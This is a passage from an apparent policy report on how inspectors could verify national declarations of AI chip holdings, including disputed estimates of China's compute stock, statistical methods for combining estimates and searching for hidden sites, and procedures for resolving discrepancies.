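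The argument about technicians is persuasive for a frontier-scale model but weaker for a training run that only just exceeds the draft's limit, which would need far fewer sites and people. MIRI also argues that governments would have located a very large share of existing chips when the agreement began, leaving few for a secret network. Inspectors checking a first declaration can't assume this, because it is what they are trying to establish. They should at least look for a single buyer behind many small clusters, which is another reason for a declaration to name each chip's owner.

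### What a declaration could cover by estimate

A declaration could list large clusters chip by chip and estimate the rest. The division below is one reasonable option for an agreement as strict as the MIRI draft.

| Holding | Treatment in the declaration |
|---|---|
| Clusters above 1,000 H100e | Full list with serial numbers; inspectors visit every site |
| 100 to 1,000 H100e | Full list; inspectors visit a random sample |
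| 16 to 100 H100e | List of the clusters that owners report, plus an estimate of the others with a range |
| Smaller groups of AI chips | National estimate from sales records |
| Gaming cards | No count; sellers report unusually large orders |

Gaming cards should stay out of the national total because they would distort it. A million RTX 5090s in private homes would add between 210,000 and 420,000 H100e to the total, but nobody could readily use them as one machine. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer cards out of their analysis and call for further research on whether the cards could be used to break an agreement.

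The estimated part could still be large enough to matter. If the 420 unlisted sites in the first capture-recapture example averaged 50 H100e each, they would hold 21,000 H100e. With 920 unlisted sites, the total would be 46,000, close to the 50,000 H100s that the state in the earlier example hid. A state could then claim that its hidden chips were in small clusters that its survey had missed. To prevent this, the parties could fix the estimate and its range before inspectors compare the declaration with sellers' records, and require the state to account chip by chip for any gap above that range.

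## Why do independent estimates of one country's stock disagree?

Published estimates of China's stock at the end of 2025 range from about 1.2 million to 2.8 million H100e, even though the analysts often used the same data. Most of the spread comes from counting different things. An inspectorate checking a Chinese declaration would have to decide which estimates, if any, could contradict it.

### Adding up the supply

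In April 2026 ChinaTalk added together every route by which Chinese companies obtain AI chips or the use of them.

| Component | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Domestic output | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
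| Sum | 2,845,000 | 1,748,500–4,815,000 |

ChinaTalk's published total is 2.8 million, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The ends of that range match the last row, so ChinaTalk seems to have added up the ends of the four component ranges. That makes the range too wide unless the four estimates are likely to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the range would be closer to 2.2 to 4 million.

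Remote use is the largest component and the least certain. ChinaTalk started from known and reported projects, the most important being a ByteDance-Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and applied a multiplier to account for unreported deals. It asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their chips serves Chinese customers, and none would say. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100e, with the low end more likely if press reports are accurate.

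### Working back from demand

Nick Corvino, also of ChinaTalk, estimated the stock from the work that China's AI systems do. The calculation has five steps:

1. Running finished models takes about 237,000 H100e working around the clock. Business customers account for 50,000 of these, on the assumption that they use about 40 percent as much as American ones. Another 45,000 go to surveillance, military and industrial systems, the figure Corvino trusts least.
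2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55 percent of the time, so this work needs 237,000 ÷ 0.55 = 431,000 H100e.
3. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. If a training chip runs for four months a year at 80 percent utilisation, it supplies 2,336 hours, so training needs about 128,000 H100e.
4. Together, that makes about 558,000 H100e.
5. Only about 20 percent of the national fleet is in use at any moment, because many chips are in transit, newly installed or in reserve. The whole fleet is therefore 558,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million H100e.

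The estimate depends mostly on the last step, the assumed utilization rate. At 30 percent the fleet would be 1.9 million H100e, and at 10 percent it would be 5.6 million. Corvino took the range from conversations and from what others in the field assume. Some evidence supports a low figure. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), from a Chinese state research institute, describes wide differences in how heavily AI computing centers are used, especially those that local governments and state-owned bodies built. ChinaTalk had earlier described chips sitting in scattered, low-quality data centers with few customers.

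However, the calculation seems to allow for idle time twice. Corvino defines the 20 percent as the share of all chips in use at a given moment, but applies it to the 558,000, which already includes idle chips. Spread over a whole year, the training hours are equivalent to about 34,000 H100e in constant use. Adding the 237,000 gives an average of 271,000 in use, and 271,000 ÷ 0.20 is only about 1.4 million.

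Official usage data suggest a much higher figure than Corvino's. China's daily use of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, reached 100 trillion by the end of 2025, according to the Fujian Government (2026). Corvino converts American business use at 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour. At that rate, 100 trillion tokens a day would keep 5.2 million H100e busy, 22 times Corvino's figure. A ChinaTalk reader did the same calculation with a later count of 140 trillion and got 7.3 million. The rate is probably too low for this purpose, since chips read text much faster than they write it and small models need less computing. Still, the method is too imprecise to test a declaration, because plausible assumptions can give 1.4 million or more than 5 million.

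### Owned, located or rented

Without the roughly one million H100e abroad, ChinaTalk's supply total falls to about 1.82 million. This is the figure to compare with a declaration if the agreement assigns chips to the country where they are located. If it assigns them by ownership, subtracting all the chips abroad would remove too much, because some are in data centers that Chinese companies built there and may own.

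Epoch AI's figures imply the same total. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies acquired about 1.16 million H100e through official channels and that another 660,000 H100e were smuggled.

| Component (H100e) | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful Nvidia and AMD imports, plus Huawei chips | 1,164,000 | 1,160,000 |
| Smaller Chinese makers | 204,000 | Not included |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 660,000 |
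| Total in China | 1,820,000 | 1,820,000 |

The match is mostly an accident. ChinaTalk took nearly everything in the first row from Epoch AI. It then added 204,000 H100e from smaller makers, which offsets Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling. If Epoch AI included the smaller makers too, its total would be about 2.02 million.

Even people who use only Epoch AI's data can arrive at different totals. Epoch AI added smuggled chips to its ownership data on 30 April 2026, according to its changelog, but shows them only if the reader switches them on. Including them raises the Chinese total by 57 percent.

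Published shares of the world's computing capacity vary for the same reason. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives China the lowest share in the table below.

| China's share | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 5% | Chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled or rented ones | Epoch AI, end of 2025 |
| About 10% | Chips sold since 2022 that ended up in China | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
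| About 14% | Chips that Chinese users can reach, including those abroad | ChinaTalk, end of 2025 |
| 15% | Known AI supercomputers located in China | Pilz and colleagues, early 2025 |

The October figure is the newest, and it is partly independent of the others because Epoch AI used customs records. Ten percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025 would be about 2 million H100e, close to the 1.82 million above. But if the October figure also covers sales in 2026, it applies to a much larger world stock, and the implied Chinese stock is much larger too. Pilz and colleagues caution that a supercomputer's location does not show who uses it, since many are available remotely.

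### The Chinese government's totals

China also publishes a national total for "intelligent computing", its term for AI computing capacity. In January 2026, Zhang Yunming, a vice minister of industry, put the total for 2025 at 1,590 EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ calculations per second. China Daily's (2026) report of his announcement does not include the number format. The National Data Administration, the government's data agency, said in its annual report in June that the total is in 16-bit operations, according to *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (Gao, 2026).

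That detail doubles the answer. Dividing the total by an H100's 16-bit speed, and then by its 8-bit speed, gives:

1,590 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) = 1.61 million H100e

1,590 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (1,979 × 10¹²) = 0.80 million H100e

In January an analyst could have defended either number. Only standard 32-bit operations were easy to rule out as the unit. An H100 performs about 67 trillion of those per second, so under that unit China would have had about 24 million H100e, more than the world's stock.

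Two later totals for the end of June 2026 differ. Xinhua (2026) reported 2,185 EFLOPS, again in 16-bit operations, from a government press conference. The Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that in August the head of the National Institute of Data Development gave a total of 2,400 EFLOPS. An official of the National Data Administration used the same figure in an article from the Digital China Summit (2026).

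| Official total | H100e if 16-bit | H100e if 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,590 EFLOPS, end of 2025 | 1.61 million | 0.80 million |
| 2,185 EFLOPS, June 2026 | 2.21 million | 1.10 million |
| 2,400 EFLOPS, June 2026 | 2.43 million | 1.21 million |

At 16-bit speed, the two June totals differ by about 217,000 H100e, perhaps because the two bodies include different data centers. A government's own figures can differ by more than four times the 50,000 chips in the earlier example even if nobody has hidden anything.

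The older official figures are even easier to misread. The industry ministry counted 90 EFLOPS of intelligent computing at the end of 2024, within a national total of 280 for all computing, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). The ministry then reported 748 EFLOPS for the first quarter of 2025, according to an article from the Digital China Summit (2025). China can't have installed that many chips in three months. The ministry had probably changed its unit, since the National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) gives the 280 in 32-bit operations. The market-research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur had already put China's intelligent computing at 725 EFLOPS in 2024, according to Gu (2025).

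The increase in the second half of 2025 is harder to explain. The official total rose from 788 EFLOPS in June (Henan Government, *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025*, 2025) to 1,590 in December. The difference is equivalent to about 811,000 H100e at 16-bit speed. Huawei's output for the whole year was only about 530,000, and lawful imports from Nvidia had largely stopped. Smuggled chips and smaller makers might make up the rest, but the ministry may also have started counting data centers it had missed before.

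The end-2025 total of 1.61 million H100e lies between ChinaTalk's estimate for lawful chips alone, 1.37 million, and its estimate with smuggled chips, 1.82 million. The range for domestic output alone is wider than the gap between those two estimates, so we can't conclude from the total that the government counted some of the smuggled chips.

Inspectors could ask for the site-by-site data behind the official total, but the government itself may not have all of it. At the end of 2025, its trial monitoring platform could track 857 EFLOPS, or 54 percent of the total (Gao, 2025, *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*). The figures for the rest presumably came from surveys and local reports. The ministry wants 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, according to *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI*, so local officials may exaggerate. But the government published the total before any agreement gave it a reason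 to understate it, so a much lower declaration would need a good explanation.

### Converting between chips

Analysts who agree on the number of chips can still disagree about their speed. Huawei has not published an 8-bit speed for its Ascend 910C, so *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) assumes that it is about twice the 16-bit speed. If the chip were no faster at 8 bits than at 16, ChinaTalk's figure of 650,000 910Cs would convert to about 250,000 H100e instead of 499,000. The estimate for chips in China would fall by 14 percent, while the official total in 16-bit operations would stay the same.

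Estimates also disagree about the mix of chip models, which matters as much as the count. For 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated 152,000 of Huawei's older 910B chips and 653,000 of its newer 910C chips, while Bernstein estimated 350,000 of each. Bernstein's total count is 13 percent lower, but its total computing capacity is 30 percent lower at ChinaTalk's conversion rates.

Two careful analysts could disagree about how fast the same stock had grown if they used different measures. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that 8-bit computing speed had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity for running AI agents, which also depends on memory and the links between chips, had grown 4.6-fold.

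### Missing and retired chips

Some chips are absent from both estimates. Epoch AI's Nvidia data begin in 2022, and ChinaTalk's count of A100s relies on them, so A100s that China bought in 2020 and 2021 are probably missing. ChinaTalk also left out Tsingmicro and Sunrise, two Chinese makers that have each shipped at least 10,000 chips, because it could not find specifications for their chips.

Broken chips cause the opposite error, because neither ChinaTalk nor Epoch AI deducts them. Epoch AI argues that retirements matter little while the world's stock is growing so quickly, and they matter little to China's total too. China lawfully bought A100s, A800s and H800s equal to about 216,000 H100e, all before the end of 2023. If a fifth of them had failed, the loss would be 43,000 H100e, or about 2 percent of China's 1.82 million total. But an inspector looking for 50,000 hidden H100s could not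 ignore a loss of that size.

### When agreement is weak evidence

ChinaTalk's two analysts reached nearly identical totals, but they may not have counted the same chips. They compared notes only after finishing, and took the match as a sign that they might be on the right track. The supply total includes a million H100e abroad, while Corvino describes the demand total of 2.8 million as the chips that China has purchased. On that definition, the comparable supply total is about 1.8 million, a million lower than Corvino's. However, some of the work that Corvino counted may run on rented chips abroad, so it is unclear what the demand total covers.

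The close match was also partly luck. If fleet utilisation were equally likely to fall anywhere between 10 and 30 percent, the demand total would be within 5 percent of 2.8 million about one time in ten.

ChinaTalk and Epoch AI agree partly because they share data. About 64 percent of ChinaTalk's total for chips in China comes from Epoch AI's sales figures. Another 8 percent comes from the CNAS smuggling estimate for 2024, which Epoch AI also used. ChinaTalk's counts of Huawei chips are identical to the central estimates of You and colleagues. If those estimates were 20 percent too high, both totals would be about 140,000 H100e too high and would still agree just as closely.

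### What to require of an outside estimate

Before using an outside estimate to check a declaration, an inspectorate should require the estimate's author to state whether it counts chips that the country's companies own, chips on the country's territory or chips that its people use, and whether it includes smuggled, stored and military chips.

The date needs the same care. China's official total rose 18 percent in the first quarter of 2026, to the 1,882 EFLOPS reported in Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). An estimate dated three months before or after the declaration could be wrong by nearly 300,000 H100e. The author should also specify whether a chip counts from sale, delivery or installation, since these can be months apart.

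To compare estimates given in different units, inspectors should first ask for the number of chips of each model, then for the speed and number format used in each conversion. They also need the inputs, including the version of each dataset, to see which estimates use the same evidence. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI publish the code for their estimation models, so inspectors could replace a doubtful input and rerun the calculation.

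Finally, the author should give an error range and explain how it was built. Suppose China had declared 1.6 million H100e on its territory at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's component ranges, excluding chips abroad, add up to 1.15 to 3.0 million, so the estimate would be no reason to call that declaration incomplete. Inspectors would learn more by comparing one chip model at a time. If the declaration listed only 800,000 H20s, against estimated sales of about 1.5 million, they could ask what had happened to the rest, even if the national total looked right.

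## How could inspectors combine the checks into a judgement?

Suppose a state declares 900,000 H100e, and inspectors have two outside estimates of what it holds. The first, based on sellers' records, is 1,000,000, with a standard error (the typical size of an estimate's error) of 100,000. The second, based on power records, is 1,100,000, with a standard error of 200,000. If errors follow a bell curve, the true number is within one standard error of the estimate about two-thirds of the time, and within two about 95 percent of the time.

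The numbers are invented, and the 10 percent error for sales is optimistic. Public estimates are much less precise, so the example assumes that inspectors have seen the sellers' private files.

### Weighting the two estimates

Inspectors should first check that the two estimates are compatible. If their errors are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of √(100,000² + 200,000²), or about 224,000, so a difference of 100,000 is unremarkable. If the estimate from power records had been 1,800,000, the two would be 3.6 standard errors apart, and inspectors would have to find out which one was wrong. *Practical Statistics* (2017) warns against combining measurements that disagree badly.

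The usual method weights each estimate by one divided by the square of its standard error. The power estimate's standard error is twice as large, so it gets a quarter of the weight of the sales estimate. The weights are therefore 0.8 and 0.2:

0.8 × 1,000,000 + 0.2 × 1,100,000 = 1,020,000

The standard error of the combined estimate is

√(0.8² × 100,000² + 0.2² × 200,000²) ≈ 89,000

The declaration is 120,000 below the combined estimate, a gap of about 1.3 standard errors. If the declaration were complete, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 9 percent of the time. Inspectors therefore have reason to ask questions, but the evidence is far too weak to support an accusation.

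### When the estimates share errors

The two estimates probably share some inputs, as ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's do. Inspectors who don't know which chips are in a building may infer them from the owner's purchases, so a mistake about the purchases would affect both estimates. Statisticians measure such a link by the correlation ρ, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that always move together. Lista (2016), in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*, gives the best weight for the second of two correlated estimates:

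weight = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) ÷ (σ₁² − 2ρσ₁σ₂ + σ₂²)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard errors of the sales and power estimates. At a correlation of 0.5, the numerator is 100,000² − 0.5 × 100,000 × 200,000, which is zero, so the best combination gives the power estimate no weight.

| Correlation | Weight of power estimate | Combined estimate | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
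| 0 | 20% | 1,020,000 | 89,000 | 1.3 |
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 1,012,500 | 97,000 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | −33% | 967,000 | 89,000 | 0.7 |

In the last row, the combined estimate is lower than both inputs because their errors are strongly linked. Both inputs are therefore probably wrong in the same direction, the less precise one by more. The power estimate is less precise and higher, so both are probably too high. *Combining parameter values or p-values* (2017) accepts this reasoning but warns that the result depends heavily on the assumed correlation, so combining such estimates may not be sensible at all.

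Inspectors will rarely know the correlation, and assuming the maximum correlation is not necessarily cautious, as Lista points out. For these two estimates, the standard error is largest at a correlation of 0.5, so inspectors could reasonably report the row for 0.5 and a gap of 1.0.

### What a national total can miss

The next table shows how often inspectors would query a declaration if they did so whenever the gap exceeded a fixed trigger. It assumes the favourable case, in which the standard error is 89,000.

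| Gap that triggers a query | Complete declaration | 100,000 H100e hidden | 260,000 H100e hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89,000 (1.0 standard error) | 16% | 55% | 97% |
| 147,000 (1.6) | 5% | 30% | 90% |
| 208,000 (2.3) | 1% | 11% | 72% |

With the middle trigger, inspectors would miss a hidden stock of 100,000 H100e more often than not. The IAEA's standard for "high confidence" is a 90 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material. In this example, national accounting would have a 90 percent chance of detecting a hidden stock only if it were at least about 260,000 H100e.

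A lower trigger would catch more omissions but raise more false alarms. If 40 states filed complete declarations, inspectors using the middle trigger would query two of them on average, and inspectors using the lowest would query six. These false alarms are tolerable if the first response is only a question.

Nuclear accounting has the same weakness. In the draft paper *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Fetter (1998) describes an American plutonium inventory in which the recorded supply exceeded the stocks and known removals by 2.8 tonnes, enough for 700 bombs at Fetter's figure of 4 kg each. There was no evidence that any of this plutonium had been lost or stolen, and most or all of the difference probably came from measurement and record-keeping errors.

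Stated margins of error can also be too small. In 1992 the CIA put Russia's nuclear arsenal at 30,000 weapons, plus or minus 5,000. Russia's atomic energy minister later said the stockpile had peaked at 45,000 warheads, which Fetter thought cast doubt on the CIA's figure.

Fetter concluded that inspectors would be unlikely to find hidden warheads unless someone who knew about them disclosed where they were. Chips are easier to find while they are running, because they need power and cooling. But the accounts cannot rule out 100,000 H100e of undeclared chips, so inspectors still have to search for sites and for people who know about them.

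### Which searches work at which size

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues rates eleven methods of locating chips, once for governments searching at home and once for foreign verifiers. The ratings cover clusters of 16, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 H100 equivalents. A rating of "somewhat useful" means verifiers can't rely on the method.

| Method | Government searching at home | Foreign verifiers |
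|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | Very useful at all sizes | Very useful at all sizes |
| Supply chain tracking | Very useful from 1,000 up; somewhat useful at 16 and 100 | Very useful at all sizes |
| Inspections | Very useful from 100 up; somewhat useful at 16 | Same |
| Storage and compensation programmes | Very useful at 16 and 100; somewhat useful at 1,000 | Somewhat useful at all sizes |
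| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful from 10,000 up; somewhat useful at 1,000 | Same |
| Power monitoring | Somewhat useful from 10,000 up | Very useful from 10,000 up |
| Human intelligence and interviews | Very useful from 100 up; somewhat useful at 16 | Somewhat useful at all sizes |
| Location tracking by chip firmware | Somewhat useful at 16 and 100 | Same |
| Sting operations | Very useful at 16 and 100 | Not rated useful |
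| Black market monitoring | Very useful at 16 and 100; somewhat useful at 1,000 | Very useful from 16 to 10,000 |
| Whistleblower programmes | Somewhat useful at all sizes | Very useful at all sizes |

These ratings are judgements, not measurements, and some are hard to follow. Foreign verifiers are rated higher than domestic authorities for tracing small clusters through the supply chain, although Scher and colleagues expect domestic authorities to have complete sales records and foreign inspectors to see only samples. Mandatory reporting gets the top rating because a report gives foreign verifiers something to check, but the report is not evidence against a government that helped to falsify it.

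The table is still useful for finding gaps in a search plan. For example, foreign verifiers can't rely on satellites or power data to find a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100e. Inspectors can confirm a suspicion about a building, but they need a reason to go there, and that would have to come mainly from sales records, the black market or whistleblowers.

The ratings for satellite images and power monitoring will also become outdated as chips need less power for the same work. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year.

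### How much a search that finds nothing should count

Inspectors can use Bayes' rule to update a suspicion with new evidence. Suppose they initially saw a 20 percent chance that the state had hidden 100,000 H100e. The accounts showed a gap of 100,000, which, with correlated errors, is about 1.6 times as likely if the state hid 100,000 as if it hid nothing. That raises the chance to about 29 percent.

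Inspectors then search for hidden sites and find nothing. Imagine 100 states in this position, 30 of which have a hidden site. If the search has an 80 percent chance of finding a real site, it exposes 24 of the 30 and misses 6. It also finds nothing in the 70 honest states. Of the 76 states where the search found nothing, 6 have a hidden site, so the suspicion falls to about 8 percent. In general,

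suspicion afterwards = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

where p is the suspicion beforehand and d is the chance that the search would find a real site.

| Chance of finding a real site | Suspicion starts at 10% | Starts at 30% | Starts at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 28% | 57% |
| 50% | 5% | 18% | 43% |
| 90% | 1% | 4% | 13% |

A weak search that finds nothing provides almost no evidence about whether the state is hiding chips. The value of d also depends on how the state would hide them. Suppose the 30 percent suspicion is split evenly between two possibilities: chips hidden in one large building, or chips spread across 100 small sites. A satellite search might have a 90 percent chance of finding the building but only a 5 percent chance of finding any of the small sites. If it finds nothing, the total suspicion falls to 18 percent, of which about 17 percentage points concern the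 small sites.

Another satellite search would therefore achieve little. Suppose that interviews and a whistleblower programme have a 60 percent chance of exposing the small sites and a 30 percent chance of exposing the large building. If they also produce nothing, the total suspicion falls to about 9 percent. This assumes the two searches fail for unrelated reasons. A government that vets its staff strictly may also be good at disguising buildings, in which case the second result should reduce suspicion by less.

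Huckett, Irvahn and colleagues apply Bayesian reasoning to nuclear inspections in *Evaluating Arms Control Treaty Monitoring System Confidence* (2024). Their model starts from an assumed level of trust in the inspected state, adds data from the monitoring equipment, and allows for the equipment's errors. They study it with simulated inspection data.

The starting suspicion is political, and rivals will not agree on it. If a search with a 50 percent chance of success finds nothing, a government that began with a suspicion of 10 percent would lower it to 5 percent, while one that began at 60 percent would still be at 43 percent. An inspectorate could avoid choosing between them by publishing its estimate of d for each size of site and letting each government do the rest of the calculation.

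### What to do about a discrepancy

Inspectors could handle a gap between a declaration and outside evidence in five steps:

1. **Questions.** They ask about particular chip models and buyers, because a question about the national total invites only a general answer.
2. **Document requests.** They ask for invoices, export papers and scrapping receipts, and compare them with copies from the other party to each deal.
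3. **Corrections.** For a limited period, the state may amend its declaration without penalty.
4. **Site visits.** They check the corrected entries and go to the addresses that the documents leave unexplained. If they already have a tip about a particular building, they should secure access before asking about it.
5. **A graded conclusion.** They report what they resolved and what is still open.

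Suppose inspectors in the invented state find invoices for 100,000 H100e that match nothing in the declaration. The table shows how the steps might resolve them.

| H100e | State's explanation | What inspectors find | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | Moved to a subsidiary abroad | The serial numbers are in the other country's declaration | Explained |
| 20,000 | Scrapped | Recyclers confirm 12,000 | 8,000 open |
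| 25,000 | Universities that the ministry had overlooked | The chips are there | Declaration corrected to 925,000 |
| 25,000 | None; the buyer has closed | An empty office at the buyer's address | Open |

At the end, 42,000 H100e are explained, the state has added 25,000 to its declaration, and 33,000 remain unexplained. Inspectors now have a list of specific chips to look for, which is much more useful than a statistical gap. But the list covers only chips with invoices in that country's name. Smuggled chips would not be on it, so explaining every chip on the list would not prove that the declaration was complete.

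*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests stronger measures for findings that remain ambiguous. Inspectors could investigate the suspect organisation more intensively, for example by visiting more of its sites or interviewing more of its staff. They could then ask for more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, they could demand that the state switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. This would be of little use in a dispute about completeness, because the state would presumably switch off only the chips it had declared.

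The same work proposes partial penalties to deter a state from building up a serious violation out of many ambiguous ones. The 33,000 open H100e might be an ambiguous violation of this kind, and counting them against any limit on the state's chips would be a mild penalty.

### Why early corrections should be free

A government that discovers 25,000 undeclared H100e in its universities can report them or keep quiet. If it cares only about penalties, it will keep quiet whenever

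chance of being caught × penalty for a discovered omission < penalty for correcting

If the chance of being caught is 20 percent, the penalty for correcting has to be less than a fifth of the penalty for a discovered omission. For small clusters, the chance of being caught may be far lower, so the penalty for correcting has to be close to zero. Penalising corrections harshly would also discourage ministries from looking for chips they had missed.

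But if states could correct their declarations without penalty indefinitely, a state could declare too little and then add only what inspectors found. Syria's many amendments, made as inspectors raised questions, show how long this can go on. The penalty-free period should therefore end on a fixed date. Scher and colleagues expect governments to register all clusters above 100 H100e within 100 days, so 100 days would be a natural length for those clusters, with more time for smaller ones.

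Inspectors should also hold back their evidence until the period ends, so that the state can't tailor its corrections to it. Fetter argues similarly, about archived intelligence, that a state has more reason to tell the truth when it doesn't know what others have recorded. Asking detailed questions early could reveal the inspectors' evidence, so the first questions should cover many ordinary purchases along with the suspicious ones.

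A correction that the state volunteers after the deadline should still count against it less than an omission that inspectors discover. Inspectors could treat unprompted corrections as a good sign, especially if some of them lower the declared total.

### Grading the conclusion

A simple pass or fail would hide most of what inspectors had learned. The IAEA already uses different conclusions for different levels of evidence. For 2024, it drew its broader conclusion, which covers both declared and undeclared material, for 75 states. For another 61 states with an additional protocol, its conclusion covered only declared material because it was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material. In 2026, the EU told the IAEA's board that 75 states had the broader conclusion and 63 were still under evaluation.

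The lower grade is therefore common and does not imply wrongdoing. A chip inspectorate could use a similar scale.

| Conclusion | When inspectors would use it |
|---|---|
| No sign of undeclared chips | They had wide access, no discrepancy is open, and they can state what size of hidden stock they would probably have found |
| Declared chips verified | Counts at declared sites match, but the search for other chips continues |
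| Open discrepancy | Particular chips are unexplained; the report gives their number |
| Declaration incomplete | They found chips that the state should have declared and did not correct in time |
| No conclusion | Access was too limited |

Inspectors would report an open discrepancy of 33,000 H100e for the hypothetical state. They should not report that the state hid this amount, because the missing receipts may only reflect poor record-keeping.

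The top grade resembles the IAEA's finding of "no evidence" in South Africa, and a stronger finding may not be possible. Fetter thought that inspectors of a disarmed nuclear state could at best report that they had no evidence of hidden material, that the declaration fitted the available records and physical evidence, and that any discrepancies were within the expected errors.

### Who decides

The IAEA separates the assessment of evidence from the political response. Its board of governors, which represents member states, asked the director general for a "comprehensive and updated assessment" of possible undeclared nuclear material in Iran (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). The agency's staff wrote the assessment, and the board then considered it. Huckett and colleagues similarly distinguish their statistical measure of confidence from the US State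 Department's determinations.

For chips, the inspectorate's technical staff should choose the grade and publish the evidence behind it as far as confidentiality allows. The declaring state could attach a reply but not change the text. Governments would then decide whether an unresolved discrepancy of 33,000 H100e justified a penalty, more inspections or no action.

If the Executive Council in the MIRI draft had to approve grades by consensus, the United States or China could block its own bad grade, just as either could apparently block an inspection. The draft also allows separate national verification, which would avoid the deadlock but might produce two conflicting conclusions. A standing commission of experts from both sides could at least settle disagreements about facts, such as whether a scrapping receipt is genuine. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should trigger a response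 to a violation and who should resolve disputes.

### Testing the method with trial declarations

Most of the probabilities in this method are guesses, and trials could replace some of them with measurements. Rehearsing the negotiations would be a cheap first step. VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a three-day workshop in which 25 people from all the UN's regional groups simulated a negotiation over how to verify nuclear warheads. Chip negotiators could rehearse the dispute over the 33,000 H100e in the same way, with some representing the state and others the inspectors.

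The next step could be a trial declaration by a cloud company, or by a friendly government for one region. The organisers would deliberately leave some sites off the list, and a separate team would try to find them. If 20 sites were missing and the team found 14, the measured detection rate would be 70 percent. With so few sites, the 95 percent confidence interval would be wide, from about 46 to 88 percent. If inspectors began with 30 percent suspicion of a state, a search that found nothing would lower it to somewhere between 5 and 19 percent. A useful trial would therefore need many more omitted sites, and separate results for each size of site.

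Some participants should file complete declarations, so that the organisers can measure false alarms too. The searchers should not know which participants these are.

A trial could also measure the correlation between the errors in different estimates. Inspectors could estimate the stocks of 30 companies from sales records and again from power records, then compare both sets of estimates with the true counts. The organisers could then calculate the correlation, which would be positive if the estimates for the same companies tended to be too high or too low in both sets. The correlation might differ in a country with other suppliers and chips.

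Volunteers would probably hide sites less carefully than a government protecting a secret programme, so inspectors should treat the measured detection rates as upper limits. The trials should also begin early. Fetter argued that states should start verifying warhead declarations while arsenals were still large and small errors did not matter, because a long record of accurate declarations would make later ones easier to believe.
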